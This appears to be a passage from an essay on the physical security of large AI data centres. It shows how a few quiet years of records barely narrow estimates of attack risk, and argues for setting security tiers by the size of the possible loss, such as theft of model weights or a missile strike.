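Ten years without a successful attack can leave a tenfold disagreement about a site's risk almost unchanged. Suppose one planner puts the chance of a successful attack on site A at 1 per cent a year, and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. The probability of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, on the first planner's estimate and 99 per cent on the second's. Someone who initially thought the two planners equally likely to be right would, after those ten years, give the first a 48 per cent chance of being right instead of 50.

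Adding more sites helps slowly. Six sites with no successful attack in five years provide 30 site-years without one. If each site's yearly chance of a successful attack were *p*, the probability of that record would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. The operator can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the chance is below about 9.5 per cent a year. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 site-years without a successful attack. Thirteen giant campuses, the number of American sites in Epoch AI's database at its launch, would need about 230 years to accumulate them. Including thousands of ordinary data centres would be faster, but few of those attract the same attackers.

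One attack in 3,000 site-years wouldn't give a precise estimate of the risk either. At the same level of confidence, it would be consistent with a yearly chance per site anywhere between about 1 in 540 and 1 in 120,000.

These calculations assume that someone would notice a successful attack. That is reasonable for a bomb but not for the theft of model weights, so weights may have been stolen from site B in years that seemed quiet. Owners do notice missing hardware, and insurers pay claims for it, so an insurer with enough clients could estimate a useful rate of hardware theft.

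### Grading by consequence

A planner who can't estimate the chance of an attack can still calculate how high it would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. The package in the earlier example costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a successful attack, so it pays for itself when half the original chance, multiplied by the loss, exceeds $1 million.

| | Site A | Site C |
|---|---|---|
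| Loss from a successful attack | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Yearly chance above which the package pays | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Quiet site-years needed for 95% confidence that the chance is lower | About 15,000 | 29 |

About 30 quiet years at sites like C would be enough to reject the package there, but no realistic record could justify rejecting it at site A. The main reason to set the tier by consequence is that the operator can establish the 500-fold difference in loss by checking what each site holds, whereas peacetime records can't establish even a tenfold difference in likelihood.

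The argument's $10 billion figure is invented, and nobody has measured what the theft of a leading model would cost the public. The argument also seems to justify any expense if the loss is large enough, so the planner still needs a rough estimate of likelihood when choosing between measures. At the prices quoted earlier, putting site A underground would add about $1 billion, or $50 million a year over 20 years. Even if the bunker prevented all of a $10 billion loss from a missile strike, it would be worth the money only if the chance of a strike were above 1 in 200 a year. Even without statistics, a planner in Ohio can reasonably judge that the chance is lower.

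Likelihood is also useful for short-term decisions. If someone threatened site C by name during a local planning dispute, its operator could pay for night patrols until the police had dealt with the threat. The site's tier could stay the same, because the threat would not change what the site contains.
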